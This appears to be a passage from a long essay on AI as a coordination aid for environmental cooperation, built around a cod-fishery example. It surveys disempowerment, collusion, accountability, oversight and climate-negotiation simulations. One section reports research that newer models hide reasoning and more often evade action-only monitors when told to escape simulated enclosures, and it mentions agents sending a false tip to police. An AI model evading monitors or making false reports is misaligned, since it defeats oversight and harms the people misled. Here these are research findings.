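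This answers the objection that AI makes framing qualitatively worse, but scale is a harder problem. A biased official misleads one ministry, but if every country around the same sea buys the same system, they will all overlook the same plans, and comparing lists with their neighbours won't reveal the omission.

### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose influence without any machine seizing it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that institutions serve human interests for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and the institutions cannot function without human work. The second reason is easy to overlook because every society so far has depended on human work. They argue that if AI systems replace people in this work, deliberate steering will weaken too.

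A state depends on its citizens to pay taxes, serve in its security forces and administer its laws. Suppose a government gets 60 of every 100 dollars of revenue from taxes on wages, and a repressive law would drive enough people out of work to cut total wages by a tenth. The law would cost the treasury 6 of every 100 dollars. If AI companies' profits had replaced most of that revenue and taxes on wages supplied only 5 of every 100 dollars, the same law would cost 50 cents. Soldiers and police can refuse orders, and a government that mistreats their families risks a mutiny. Autonomous weapons and automated surveillance would remove much of that risk. Officials and judges also soften rules when they apply them, which software might not do.

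Each replacement of people with AI makes sense to whoever makes it, so no conspiracy is necessary. A firm that insists on human review loses business to faster rivals, and a state that keeps human administrators may fall behind its neighbours. Firms can then spend their gains on lobbying for rules that favour more replacement. Some remedies only shift the problem elsewhere. If a state taxes AI profits to support people who have lost their jobs, those people come to depend on a state that no longer needs them.

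In the fishery, the ministry currently relies on skippers to report their catches honestly. Skippers who hate a quota falsify their logbooks, so the minister has a reason to visit the harbours before signing one. With cameras, satellites and drones, the ministry could enforce the quota without anyone's goodwill. The minister would still sign and the fishers would still vote, but the fishers would have lost a source of influence that isn't written into any constitution.

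Kulveit and colleagues describe a chain of plausible steps but don't estimate how far societies have moved along it. Their main historical parallel is the rentier state, which lives on income from oil or similar sources and tends to be less accountable to its citizens. The parallel is imperfect. Norway found oil in 1969 and remained a democracy, which suggests that institutions built beforehand can survive new sources of revenue. But Norway's oil did not replace its soldiers, officials and judges, and most Norwegian adults still worked and paid tax.

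Giving up coordination aids might leave people less able to resist this process. Kulveit and colleagues observe that a country that restricts AI to protect its citizens' influence forgoes economic gains, so the most powerful economies could become the ones where people have the least power. Restrictions therefore need international coordination. Even then, Kulveit and colleagues expect these to be mostly stopgaps, and they propose better forecasting, tools for collective bargaining, and AI delegates that can defend people's interests as quickly as automated institutions act. If countries would all prefer to keep their citizens influential but each fears falling behind, a good coordination aid would address the cause of this collective-action problem.

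That defence is strong, but it covers only some aids. A tool that searches for a deal between trade unions and employers still needs both to accept it. But when a delegate bargains for members who have stopped reading its reports, their consent is little more than a formality. Kulveit and colleagues list the difference between helpful augmentation and harmful displacement as an open research question. A rough test of whether an aid has preserved people's influence would be to ask if they can still block a decision, such as the fishers' quota, by refusing to cooperate.

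### Cartels, coups and premature lock-in

People who want to fix prices or seize power need trust, information and a way to catch cheats, just as treaty partners do. Anything that supplies these to treaty partners can also supply them to people whose cooperation harms outsiders.

Take two fish exporters. Each earns 10 million euros a year if they compete, and 15 million if they secretly fix prices. An exporter that breaks the pact by undercutting the other earns 20 million a year until the other notices, after which both compete forever. Each counts next year's money at a fraction δ of this year's. If cheating stays hidden for *t* years, keeping the pact pays when

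15 ≥ 20(1 − δ*ᵗ*) + 10δ*ᵗ*,

which means δ*ᵗ* ≥ 1/2. With δ at 0.8, the pact survives if the exporters can detect cheating within about three years. An AI auditor with access to both firms' sales records might detect it in a day, and then the pact would hold between even very impatient firms. The arithmetic would be the same if the two firms had promised to spare the cod, so nobody can design an auditor that makes only good promises easier to keep. Software may not even need instructions to collude. In simulations by Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020), simple pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating.

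A coup is also a coordination problem, because officers will join only if they expect enough others to join, and asking them is dangerous. A mediator that kept every answer secret until enough people had agreed would protect plotters, but it would equally protect citizens who wanted to organise a general strike against the coup.

A possible reply draws on the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that small groups organise more easily than large ones because each member receives a larger share of what the group achieves. Five exporters can also meet more easily than five million shoppers. Making coordination easier should therefore help large, scattered groups most, and these include most of a cartel's victims.

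This reply works well for tools that help people talk and bargain, but less well for confidential monitoring. Price-fixers cannot ask a court to enforce their contract, so a private auditor would give them a way to hold each other to it, which honest firms already have. Developers could offer discussion tools to everyone but confidential auditors only to parties that register their agreement with a competition authority. But as capable models with public weights spread, a determined cartel could build its own auditor.

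Premature lock-in can happen without bad intentions. The economist Brian Arthur showed that an inferior technology can stay dominant because so many people already use it. Suppose nine countries around a sea each choose software for negotiating quotas, and the value of a system to a country is its quality plus one point for every other country using it. If all nine use a system of quality 5, each gets 13. When a system of quality 9 appears, a country that switches alone gets only 9, although each would get 17 if they all switched together. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* extends Arthur's idea to habits of trust, arguing that people who each sensibly stop checking AI output can together lower the standards everyone relies on.

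Agreements can become fixed too. Treaties have usually left some slack, because inspectors miss things and governments quietly ignore clauses that have stopped making sense. A treaty with perfect automated enforcement that could be changed only with every party's consent would preserve its original mistakes. A coordination aid could help the nine countries switch software together, and expiry dates could force parties to renegotiate. However, the supplier of the old software and the countries that the old quotas favoured would have a strong incentive to delay.

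### The Green Leviathan

The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh (2021), in *Green Leviathan or the Poetics of Political Liberty*, asks whether saving the planet with AI would deprive people of their political freedom. The book opens with a story, retold in Ritter's (2022) review *Freedom in the Age of Climate Change*, about a militant environmentalist who leaves prison after twenty years and finds the world green again. Smart technologies have prevented a catastrophe by controlling and manipulating everyone's behavior, so the whole world has become a prison. The title refers to Thomas Hobbes, who argued in the seventeenth century that people need an all-powerful ruler, the Leviathan, to save them from a war of all against all.

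Coeckelbergh (2023), in *Freedom in the Anthropocene*, sets out the dilemma more formally. If people do what they want, climate change will get worse. A government can forbid harmful behaviour, but this restricts negative freedom, the absence of interference. Or it can nudge people by making the greener option easier to choose. Nudging forbids nothing, but it bypasses people's reasoning and so damages positive freedom, the ability to govern oneself. AI is very good at nudging, as online shops' recommendations show. A worldwide system that combined bans and nudges might protect the climate but leave people with neither kind of freedom. Coeckelbergh compares its defenders to Dostoyevsky's Grand Inquisitor, who claims that freedom is a burden and that people are better off without it.

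Coeckelbergh calls the scenario science fiction, but uses it to argue for a different account of freedom. Following Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, he treats freedom as a set of capabilities, the things a person is actually able to do and be, such as living a long life, living with others and taking part in politics. On this account, a person can be unfree even when nobody interferes, and a restriction can leave people freer overall. For example, a quota limits how much cod a skipper can land this year, but it can help prevent a collapse in the stock that would stop everyone in the harbour from living by fishing, including people too young to hold a licence.

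The account also gives a reason to reject the Leviathan. Taking part in politics is one of the capabilities, so people fed and housed by a wise machine would still lack an important freedom if they had no say in its rules. Coeckelbergh wants citizens to negotiate how a society distributes capabilities, with the help of AI. AI could, for example, show who causes environmental damage and who suffers from it, since talk of what "humanity" does to the climate hides large differences in responsibility.

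The dilemma is also empirically weak, because it treats authoritarian rule as a possible solution to the environmental problem even though the record of such rule is poor. Soviet planners diverted the rivers that fed the Aral Sea to irrigate cotton, and most of the sea dried up. A government that cannot hear complaints also misses the information they contain.

The capability account is better at judging policies than at settling disputes between people. A strict quota may bankrupt a skipper but preserve fishing for the skipper's grandchildren, and the theory does not rank the skipper's loss against what the grandchildren would lose without the quota. A would-be Leviathan could also claim to expand capabilities. Ritter doubts whether strong, democratic global institutions are politically possible. If they are not, the practical alternative to a green Leviathan may be weaker agreements between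 states, which have the trust and enforcement problems that coordination aids are supposed to ease.

### Who answers for the quota

Suppose the system proposes 50,000 tonnes, the minister signs, and within three years the cod are nearly gone. Investigators find that the system had learned to treat good catches as a sign of plentiful fish. Catches had stayed good because the last shoals crowded together and boats with sonar found them easily. Scientists made a similar mistake off Newfoundland without AI. Canada closed the northern cod fishery there in 1992, and about 30,000 people lost their jobs.

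People are normally held responsible for what they control. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, says that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely among suitable alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the operating instructions transfer control from the maker to the user. If someone uses a candle properly and burns down the house, they are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the maker is. A machine that keeps learning after its sale fits neither case. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor. The maker could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings, and no user had told it to wait. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to be responsible.

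Everyone involved in setting the quota has a similar excuse. The developer's program learned as intended, and it took the bad rule from the ministry's own records. The ministry's staff had no manual that warned them about crowded shoals. The minister had a summary that described the fish stock as healthy.

An expert could verify each proposal. Matthias rejects this for a cancer-detection system meant for rural areas without pathologists, since nobody would need the system if an expert were always there. His objection applies less well to fisheries, because a ministry sets perhaps a few dozen quotas a year and could check the important ones independently, even if it could not repeat all of the system's work.

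Losing control of the machine probably doesn't remove all responsibility either, because people still decide whether to use it. A minister who knowingly relies on a system that nobody can predict to manage a fishery can be held responsible for taking that risk. Matthias accepts a version of this argument for manufacturers who fail to warn buyers of known dangers. One can even argue that too many people are responsible for harm from AI, since developers, buyers, supervisors and regulators all play a part. The practical difficulty would then be dividing the responsibility among them.

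Compensation alone would not settle the matter. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four gaps, which in the fishery would look like this.

| Gap | What is missing |
|---|---|
| Culpability | A person who deserves blame or punishment for the collapse |
| Moral accountability | A person who understands what happened well enough to explain it to the fishers |
| Public accountability | An official who can justify the decision to parliament or a court |
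| Active responsibility | People who saw it as their job, before the harm, to prevent it |

An insurance fund could pay every crew in full and leave all four gaps open.

### The risk of blaming the wrong person

Public anger may instead fall on the nearest human operator. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this pattern in "Moral Crumple Zones" (2019). Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, a moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having had little control over it, which protects the technology and its makers. In one of Elish's cases, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested that it was shut, because the light showed only whether the panel had sent a signal to close it. Many early accounts nevertheless blamed the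 operators.

In the ministry, the crumple zone might be a junior biologist who is listed as the reviewer but had twenty minutes for the review and no access to the system's training data. After the collapse, the minister dismisses the biologist, and the ministry uses the same system again the following autumn.

The minister's position is different because, in many parliamentary systems, ministers take office on the understanding that they answer for their department's failures, including those they could not have prevented. A resignation can therefore be fair without proof of personal fault. Nobody can shame or imprison a program, even one with a minister's title, such as the system Albania appointed in 2025. Still, although ministerial responsibility lets parliament question somebody, it does not give anyone a reason to repair the software.

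### Legitimacy when nobody can follow the reasons

Even if the quota is correct and the cod recover, the fishers may still have a complaint. In "The Threat of Algocracy" (2016), the philosopher John Danaher argued that the legitimacy of a public decision depends partly on whether the people it binds can take part in the procedure and understand it. He argued that under algocracy, or government by algorithm, procedures become less legitimate as officials rely more on systems whose workings people cannot follow, even if the results improve. The argument resembles an old objection to rule by experts.

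Few fishers can follow a conventional stock assessment either, so AI should be compared with existing procedures. It may even make quotas easier to understand, because a system could answer each skipper's questions in plain language and show how the quota would change if the survey had missed a shoal. Danaher considered several ways to resist or accommodate algocracy and doubted they would suffice, but he wrote before AI systems could hold such conversations.

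An explanation adds legitimacy only if it gives the real reasons for the proposal. A language model could write a persuasive explanation of a fishing quota that a separate program had calculated for other reasons. The fishers would then wrongly believe that they understood the decision.

### When human oversight fails

Many governments try to solve these problems by requiring a person to oversee the algorithm. The legal and technology scholar Ben Green examined 41 such policies in "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms" (2022). Green found that the policies rely on abilities that people mostly lack, such as judging when an algorithm has made a mistake. Worse, the requirement can make a faulty system seem acceptable, because officials can point to the human who is supposedly in charge.

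Oversight is hard partly because serious errors are rare. Suppose 5 of the system's 100 proposed quotas are seriously wrong, and officials who reject a proposal always repair a bad quota and spoil a good one. If they reject ten proposals at random, they will on average repair 0.5 bad quotas and spoil 9.5 good ones, raising the number of bad quotas from 5 to 14. Review helps only if most of the rejected proposals are bad. Because good proposals outnumber bad ones by 19 to 1, officials must be more than 19 times as likely to reject a bad proposal as a good one. Real officials would not spoil every good quota they rejected, so the required ratio is lower in practice, but it rises as the system becomes more accurate. In experiments, people paired with AI have on average done worse than the better of the two alone.

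Green would shift the burden to institutions by requiring an agency to show, before using an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the decision and that the proposed human oversight works in practice. The public could then review and approve the agency's case. For the fishery, this would mean testing the ministry's reviewers on past quotas, including some known to be bad, before relying on their approval. The test is feasible, but it provides little evidence of whether reviewers would catch kinds of mistakes that nobody has yet seen.

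### Tracking and tracing

The debate about autonomous weapons produced a more demanding standard than a signature. Campaigners and diplomats called for "meaningful human control" without agreeing on what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) define the term in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They point out that a person can be present in a process without controlling it, for example by pressing a button whenever a light comes on. A person can also have real power over what a machine does without understanding what it can do.

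Their account adapts a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people control an action if it responds to reasons and comes from a process that is their own. The adapted version sets two conditions for machines. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. Under the tracing condition, every outcome must be traceable to at least one person involved in the system's design or operation who understood the system and their own responsibility for its effects.

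The ministry could test tracking by changing the inputs. If the minister has decided that no harbour should lose its only livelihood, the proposed quota should change when one harbour has no other work. If surveys find fewer young cod, the quota should fall even when catches are good. The system in the example fails the second test because it based its quota on catches instead of the fish stock.

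It also fails the tracing condition. The minister understood the role but didn't know how the system worked, and the developer who understood the program didn't know how cod crowd together. To meet the condition, the ministry would need someone, such as a chief scientist, who knew how the system could fail, had the power to stop it, and had accepted responsibility beforehand. Such a person would also fill much of the gap in active responsibility. Merely giving a biologist the title would create another crumple zone.

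Under these conditions, control does not require a person to approve each decision. A system that adjusted quotas weekly might satisfy both conditions if it followed rules that people understood and could change. The minister's annual signature does not satisfy either one. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tie tracking to the reasons of those who design and deploy a system, and the fishers do neither. The ministry could have full control of a quota system designed without regard for anyone it affects, so the conditions address accountability better than legitimacy.

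### Models that are becoming harder to monitor

Tracing is harder if experts cannot tell what a system is doing. On 2 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models before their release, published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. In it, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

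Developers commonly use one AI model to monitor an agent run by another. The monitor reads the agent's actions, the reasoning the agent writes while it works, or both, and blocks harmful steps. According to the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), recent models solve more hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and can better control what their written reasoning reveals when testers ask them to. When testers told models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, the newer ones more often got past a monitor that had access only to their actions. The institute does not think other methods can yet fully replace readable reasoning.

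These tests involved general-purpose agents, some of which had been told to escape. A ministry that needs only a forecast could avoid the problem by using a narrow statistical model of cod, which makes no plans that it could hide. But such a model cannot interview skippers, draft a compromise or negotiate with a neighbouring state. The institute's findings matter more to a ministry as it hands more of those tasks to a general agent. An investigator might then have the agent's explanation of the quota and no way to confirm it.

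In *Suspicious Minds*, the legal scholars O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that developers should not make AI systems more capable at the expense of making them harder to scrutinize. They cite several incidents from 2026, including one in which Anthropic's agents sent a false tip to a real police department. A government could write a similar principle into its purchasing rules and accept a weaker system that is easier to scrutinize. But it would be under pressure to relax those rules when negotiating with a country that used the stronger system.

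### AI's own use of resources

AI used to coordinate ecological action also consumes energy, water and minerals. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025), a report for the German Informatics Society, cites a consultancy's projection that data centres worldwide will need 171 to 219 gigawatts by 2030, up from about 60 in 2023. AI would account for around 70 percent of their capacity. Google's emissions were 51 percent higher in 2024 than in 2019, despite gains in efficiency and purchases of renewable power. If AI tools for protecting the environment depend on this expansion, they also add to the pressure on it.

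A single coordination aid may directly use little energy. If the fisheries system used 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year, that would be the energy in about 1,000 litres of diesel, which a large trawler can burn in a day. The projections cover every use of AI, from advertising to film-making, and quota models make up a tiny part of the total. Better compliance with an agreement on one fishery could easily save more energy than the system used.

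The indirect effects are harder to dismiss. Schön and colleagues warn of rebound effects, as with self-driving cars, and of path dependence, in which societies build so much around a technology that they cannot easily change course. Software that predicts where cod will gather helps boats catch them as well as helping a ministry protect them. The boats save fuel if there is a binding quota, but without one they deplete the stock sooner. Coeckelbergh notes that AI companies also sell systems to oil and gas firms that use them to extract more fuel.

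Schön and colleagues based their framework on a literature review and six expert interviews, and did not estimate how large the indirect harm will be. Their evidence is therefore a stronger reason to measure each system's effects than to reject AI in general. They propose that developers complete standard environmental assessments before releasing models or expanding infrastructure, and that independent bodies verify the figures. Countries competing for data centres may be reluctant to impose such rules alone, which makes AI's environmental harm another collective-action problem.

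### Proposed safeguards

Contestability gives people affected by a decision the right to see the reasons for it, challenge it and have it changed. In the fishery, the ministry could publish the draft proposal with its data and settings, and an appeals panel could order a new calculation. Skippers who had noticed the cod crowding together might have saved the stock by challenging the proposal. But a village with four boats cannot afford the analysts and AI systems that a trawler company can, and future generations cannot appeal at all. A panel that considers every objection may also not finish before the season opens.

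An audit tests a system against claims about how it works. The AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a May 2026 summary of research that drew on 25 expert interviews, divides oversight into audits before deployment, monitoring during use and investigation after incidents. An auditor could have given the fisheries system data from Newfoundland in the 1980s and checked whether it recommended large catches. But a learning system may change after it passes, as the lift in Matthias's example did, and a general-purpose model might behave differently if it could recognise a test. Auditors also need access, which a supplier can refuse, citing commercial secrecy, unless the contract or the law requires it.

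Several independent systems can catch mistakes that one would miss. If three systems each propose a bad fishing quota 10 percent of the time and their errors are unrelated, at least two will be wrong only 2.8 percent of the time. But if half of each system's errors come from a flaw in shared catch records that misleads all three at once, a majority will be wrong nearly 6 percent of the time. Buying from three companies helps little if they trained their models on the same data, and a ministry might not discover the overlap until all three failed. When the systems disagree, proposing for example 30,000, 50,000 and 70,000 tonnes, somebody must choose among them and may pick the most convenient figure.

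Reversibility limits the damage when the other safeguards fail. A ministry can make a system's authority expire after two years, try it on one fish stock first, and keep the old method running alongside it. Each measure costs money, and the old method is an easy target for budget cuts as long as the new system seems to work. Some effects also persist after a decision is reversed. A minister can withdraw a quota quickly, but a depleted stock can take decades to recover. Canada banned commercial fishing for northern cod in 1992 and did not lift the ban until 2024. Similarly, a ministry that has dismissed its biologists will have to keep using a system it no longer trusts while it trains replacements.

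## Computer simulations of people and AI agents facing shared risks

A government that doubts whether a coordination aid will work could first test it in a simulation, where a failed treaty harms nobody. The simulation only shows what follows from its assumptions. Suppose a voluntary fishing quota fails in a simulation where boat owners care only about this year's profit. This shows that such a quota fails when owners are that selfish, but not that real owners behave this way.

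Simulations are useful because a researcher can change one assumption at a time. If a treaty succeeds only in runs where nobody can break it, its designers know they still have to solve enforcement. But if every run makes the same assumption about how states behave, more runs won't test that assumption.

### Climate negotiations in RICE-N

*AI for Global Climate Cooperation* (Zhang, Williams and colleagues, 2022) introduced RICE-N, a simulated world for testing the rules of climate negotiations. RICE-N adds trade, tariffs and negotiation to RICE, the economist William Nordhaus's model of regional economies and the climate. Its regions are fictitious, but their parameters come from real data. Production causes emissions, and warming reduces each region's wealth. Every five simulated years, each region decides how much to save, how far to cut emissions, what to trade and what tariffs to charge.

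The regions learn by trial and error. They play through the simulation many times, and a neural network makes the choices that earned more reward more likely. A region's reward in each period is

*L*/(1 − α) × (*C*/*L*)^(1−α),

where *L* is its population, *C* is its consumption, and α sets how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Nothing in the formula rewards a cooler planet for its own sake. A region cuts emissions only if it expects to consume more later as a result, or if an agreement requires it.

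Researchers insert a negotiation protocol before these decisions. In a simple version, each region offers every other region a deal: "I will cut by at least this much if you cut by at least that much." The standard set-up has 27 regions, which makes 702 offers. Each region accepts or rejects the offers it receives. Its strictest accepted promise becomes its minimum, and the program removes every lower setting from its options. Zhang and colleagues found less warming with this protocol than without negotiation, but they acknowledge that this version is less realistic because regions cannot break their promises.

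A protocol's score combines its climate and economic results, each measured on a scale set by two extreme policies, no emission cuts and complete cuts. A protocol can produce several outcomes, and its score is the area they cover on a graph of the two scales. Suppose one outcome scores 0.8 for climate and 0.6 for the economy. Alone it covers an area of 0.48. If the same protocol can also produce an outcome with 0.6 for climate and 0.8 for the economy, the two together cover 0.60. The score therefore rewards protocols that produce good trade-offs, and people choose among those trade-offs.

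A protocol called Basic Club won a competition built on RICE-N with a score of 0.92, against 0.72 for the runner-up, according to the *AI For Global Climate Cooperation 2023 Competition Proceedings* (2023). Wozny, Renting and colleagues (2023) explain in *AI4GCC* that regions propose levels of emission cuts every five years, and each must carry out the highest level it accepts. Regions at the same level form a club, which charges higher tariffs on goods from regions that cut less. For example, a club at level 9 must charge a region at level 7 a tariff of at least 3.

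Over a century, the simulated world warmed by 2.09°C with Basic Club and by 4.43°C with no protocol. When Wozny and colleagues let regions break their promises, warming rose to 3.20°C, so almost half the benefit disappeared. They also admit that tariffs in RICE-N do not affect rewards as expected. The lower warming with Basic Club may therefore come more from unbreakable promises than from the threat of tariffs, and it is weak evidence that real climate clubs would work.

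In the version that allowed regions to defect, those with carbon-heavy economies paid far more to cut emissions (a correlation of 0.94), and those with less advanced technology also tended to pay more. In a later paper on RICE-N, Zhang, Williams and colleagues (2025) report that both the bilateral protocol and Basic Club reduced warming at a minor cost in production and shared the costs more fairly than no negotiation did. This fairer split could still burden poor regions heavily.

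Small changes to the set-up can also have large effects. Dai (2023), in *Explore the possibility of advancing climate negotiations*, tested clubs based on trade groups. When the five largest regions started in five separate clubs, the world warmed over 0.8°C less than when they started together, with almost the same output. Dai traced the difference to deeper emission cuts in some periods but could not explain why the regions made them. The result is of little use to a diplomat because nobody knows whether its cause exists outside the simulation.

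Better simulations can't solve the problem of getting states to accept a protocol. *Exploring Global Climate Cooperation through AI* (Marjou, Braud and Fromentoux, 2023) points out that at least a majority of the players must first agree on one. States that would lose from a carbon club have a reason to reject its rules before negotiating under them.

### Promises that countries can break

In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation* (Moll-Elsborg, Lassen and Pereira, 2026), simulated countries can break their promises but are penalised if they do. The four identical countries negotiate in pairs every year from 2016 to 2085. Each learns to minimise its own costs from climate damage, emission cuts and penalties.

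Promises without penalties did little. With medium climate damage, the countries' combined score was between −89.5 and −88.2, worse than the −87.1 they would have got by all making the same fixed effort. Free-riding explains the gap. If one country did less while the other three kept to that effort, it gained 0.09 and each of the others lost about 0.09.

A low penalty raised the combined score to between −85.9 and −85.1, although the countries still broke some promises. A medium penalty stopped them from breaking any. With a high penalty, countries avoided ambitious promises, and the combined score fell to −88.5 in the worst of three runs. Peak warming was still about 1.47°C, as it was with a medium penalty, compared with about 1.55°C with no penalty.

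Moll-Elsborg and colleagues call the work a proof of concept. Their model applies the penalty automatically, whereas real governments would have to agree to punish a trading partner and then bear the cost of doing so. The Paris Agreement instead relies on transparency and reputation.

### Language models in place of countries

Language models can argue and bargain in words, so they seem better suited to simulating diplomacy than agents that only choose numbers. *TradeWar* (2026) uses them to simulate trade negotiations in a stylised, anonymised setting and is not intended for real policy recommendations. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) has them play games from international relations theory, but does not claim that they behave like human leaders or states.

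According to research reviewed in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026), language models that bargain with people tend to concede where a person would hold out, and persistent opponents can exploit them. A simulated treaty conference might therefore reach agreement because the models playing the delegates gave in too easily.

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested five models in the collective-risk dilemma, in which each player has 40 units and an equal share of the target is 20. They chose models of the kind a company might deploy in large numbers, so the results may not apply to the strongest systems. The prompt called the common pool a "climate account", and the players couldn't talk to each other. The risk of loss ranged from zero to 100 percent. Below 50 percent, a group does best on average if nobody contributes, and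 above 50 percent, if it exactly reaches the target.

| Model, playing with copies of itself | Average payment at zero risk | Games reaching the target | Average expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 10.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 5.0 |

The best possible payoff, averaged across risk levels, was 25.5. Four of the five models contributed about 20 units at every positive risk level, and four contributed even when there was nothing to protect. Grok reached the target every time but kept contributing afterwards. Qwen3 contributed its share for nine rounds but usually nothing in the tenth, which left its groups just short of the target.

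Three of the models could usually identify which strategy earned more at a given risk, but they didn't change what they paid. When Huynh and colleagues told the players that only their own final cash mattered, most stopped paying at zero risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna went from paying little at low risk to paying its full share at high risk. A delegate that explains a treaty correctly might therefore still bargain badly over it. One bad delegate can also make an agreement fail. Groups of six Gemini players always met the target, but groups of five Gemini players and one Qwen3 player met it in only 11 of 30 games.

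### Why reliable agents can make people give less

GPT-5.6 Luna paid about half its usual share when its five partners were copies of the overgenerous Grok. In *The art of compensation*, Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2022) had predicted a similar response from people who work with cooperative AI agents. In their model, 100 simulated people play a one-round version of the dilemma in groups of six. Some group members are AI agents that pay with a fixed probability. Paying costs a tenth of a player's savings. If too few members pay, everyone has a 90 percent chance of losing everything.

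The simulated people learn by imitation. From time to time, one of them compares results with another and may copy that person's choice. Someone who doesn't pay switches to paying with probability

1/(1 + *e*^(−β(*f*_C − *f*_D))),

where *f*_C and *f*_D are the average results of those who pay and those who don't, and β sets how strongly people respond to the difference.

A person's payment helps only if it is decisive, meaning that the group would otherwise fall one payment short. A decisive payment costs 0.1 and raises the payer's expected result by 0.9, so paying is worthwhile when the chance of being decisive is above one in nine. If a group needs three payers and three AI agents always pay, no person's payment is ever decisive, so the simulated people learn to keep their money.

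A simplified calculation, which assumes that each person pays with the same probability *x*, shows what happens with fewer agents. In a group without agents, a person's payment decides the outcome when exactly two of the other five pay, which has probability 10*x*²(1 − *x*)³. People settle at an *x* of about 0.72, where this probability equals one in nine. The same method gives the other rows.

| AI agents that always pay | People who pay | Groups that succeed | Share of payers below which paying dies out |
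|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72% | 95% | 13% |
| 1 | 65% | 95% | 3% |
| 2 | 52% | 95% | No such point |
| 3 | 0% | 100% | Nobody needs to pay |

One or two agents don't raise the success rate of a group that already cooperates, because people reduce their own payments by enough to cancel the benefit. The agents do help a group that has not yet started to cooperate. Without them, if fewer than 13 percent of people pay, one person's payment rarely decides the outcome, and the remaining payers stop paying. With two reliable agents, one person can save the group even if no other person pays, so somebody always has a reason to start.

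Agents can increase human payments when the target is hard to reach. If a group needs five payers and has no agents, more than about 45 percent of people must already be paying before joining is worthwhile for others. With four reliable agents, one person's payment is enough to reach the target, and the share of people who pay settles at about 89 percent. Terrucha and colleagues found the same pattern in their full simulation. They also found that at high risk, people paid more when agents paid nothing, because the group could then succeed only if people paid.

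Groups may do worse with almost reliable agents than with no agents. In the model, the agents in a group either all pay or all fail to pay. If three agents pay 90 percent of the time in a group that needs three payers, a human payment can matter in at most one group in ten. That is too few to make paying worthwhile, so people stop paying and the group fails 10 percent of the time, twice as often as without agents. If the agents failed independently, people would have more reason to make up for missing payments. But copies of one AI model can fail together, as Qwen3's did in the final round.

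The low cost of paying also affects the results. If paying cost half of a player's savings, as a fair share does in the laboratory game, people would pay only if the chance that their payment decided the outcome exceeded 56 percent. In a group of six people who need three payers, that chance never exceeds 35 percent, so nobody would pay. With two reliable agents, about 18 percent of people would pay and the group would succeed about 54 percent of the time. Reliable agents are thus most valuable when cooperation is expensive, but the model leaves out the cost of funding their contributions. It also leaves out guilt, habit and anger at free-riders, any of which might keep real people paying.

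### The price of a fast consensus

Members of a group may also disagree about what to do. Song and Taylor (2022), in *Coupling Asymmetry Optimizes Collective Dynamics over Multiplex Networks*, model a decision by 21 company executives, each with a personal AI adviser. The executives influence one another through a real mentoring network, and the advisers communicate through a randomly generated network. Each participant's position is a number, positive for yes and negative for no, that keeps moving towards the numbers of those who influence them.

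A setting called δ controls whether the people or their AI advisers have more influence. At 1 the people influence the advisers but not the reverse, at −1 the advisers influence the people but not the reverse, and at 0 influence is equal. When the two groups are strongly linked, the people's starting views make up (1 + δ)/2 of the final consensus. In this network, agreement came fastest when δ was about −0.5 and discussion among the people was slowed relative to discussion among the advisers. At that value of δ, the people's starting views make up only about a quarter of the consensus.

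Suppose every executive starts at +1 and every adviser at −1. The fastest arrangement settles at −0.5, so the answer is no even though every human wanted yes. Setting δ to +0.5 would change the answer to yes but slow agreement.

Speed is not evidence of quality here, because the model contains no right answer. If the question were how many cod are left, and the advisers forecast better than the executives, giving the advisers three quarters of the weight could be sensible. But if the question were which harbour should stop fishing, the same weighting would take authority over a value judgement away from people. Song and Taylor warn against applying their numbers to real decisions, because the best setting depends on the particular networks, and say that designers should also consider matters such as trust.

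### Simulated stakeholders

*KITA AI* (Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for simulating policy debates that can end a debate by reporting that its participants still disagree. A clear account of a disagreement can be more useful to a policymaker than a quick consensus. The system first lists the affected groups and gives each one a simulated representative with a demographic background and a set of values. The representatives then propose policies and object to one another's arguments. An objection must quote the claim it attacks, and a representative who leaves it unanswered concedes the point. The system then evaluates the surviving proposals by several standards, such as the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.

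The first step, listing the participants, matters most because later steps cannot restore a missing group. A simulated debate about cod might include trawler companies and inshore fishers but omit cannery workers. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues let users choose the participants, but this helps only if users know whom the system has left out.

The representatives may also agree more than the people they represent. *Preserving Disagreement* (2026) reports that simulated evaluators tend to choose the same option whatever values they are assigned. Some of this agreement came from using one model for everyone, since using a different small language model for each set of values reduced it, from 70.9 to 46.1 percent in a child-welfare scenario.

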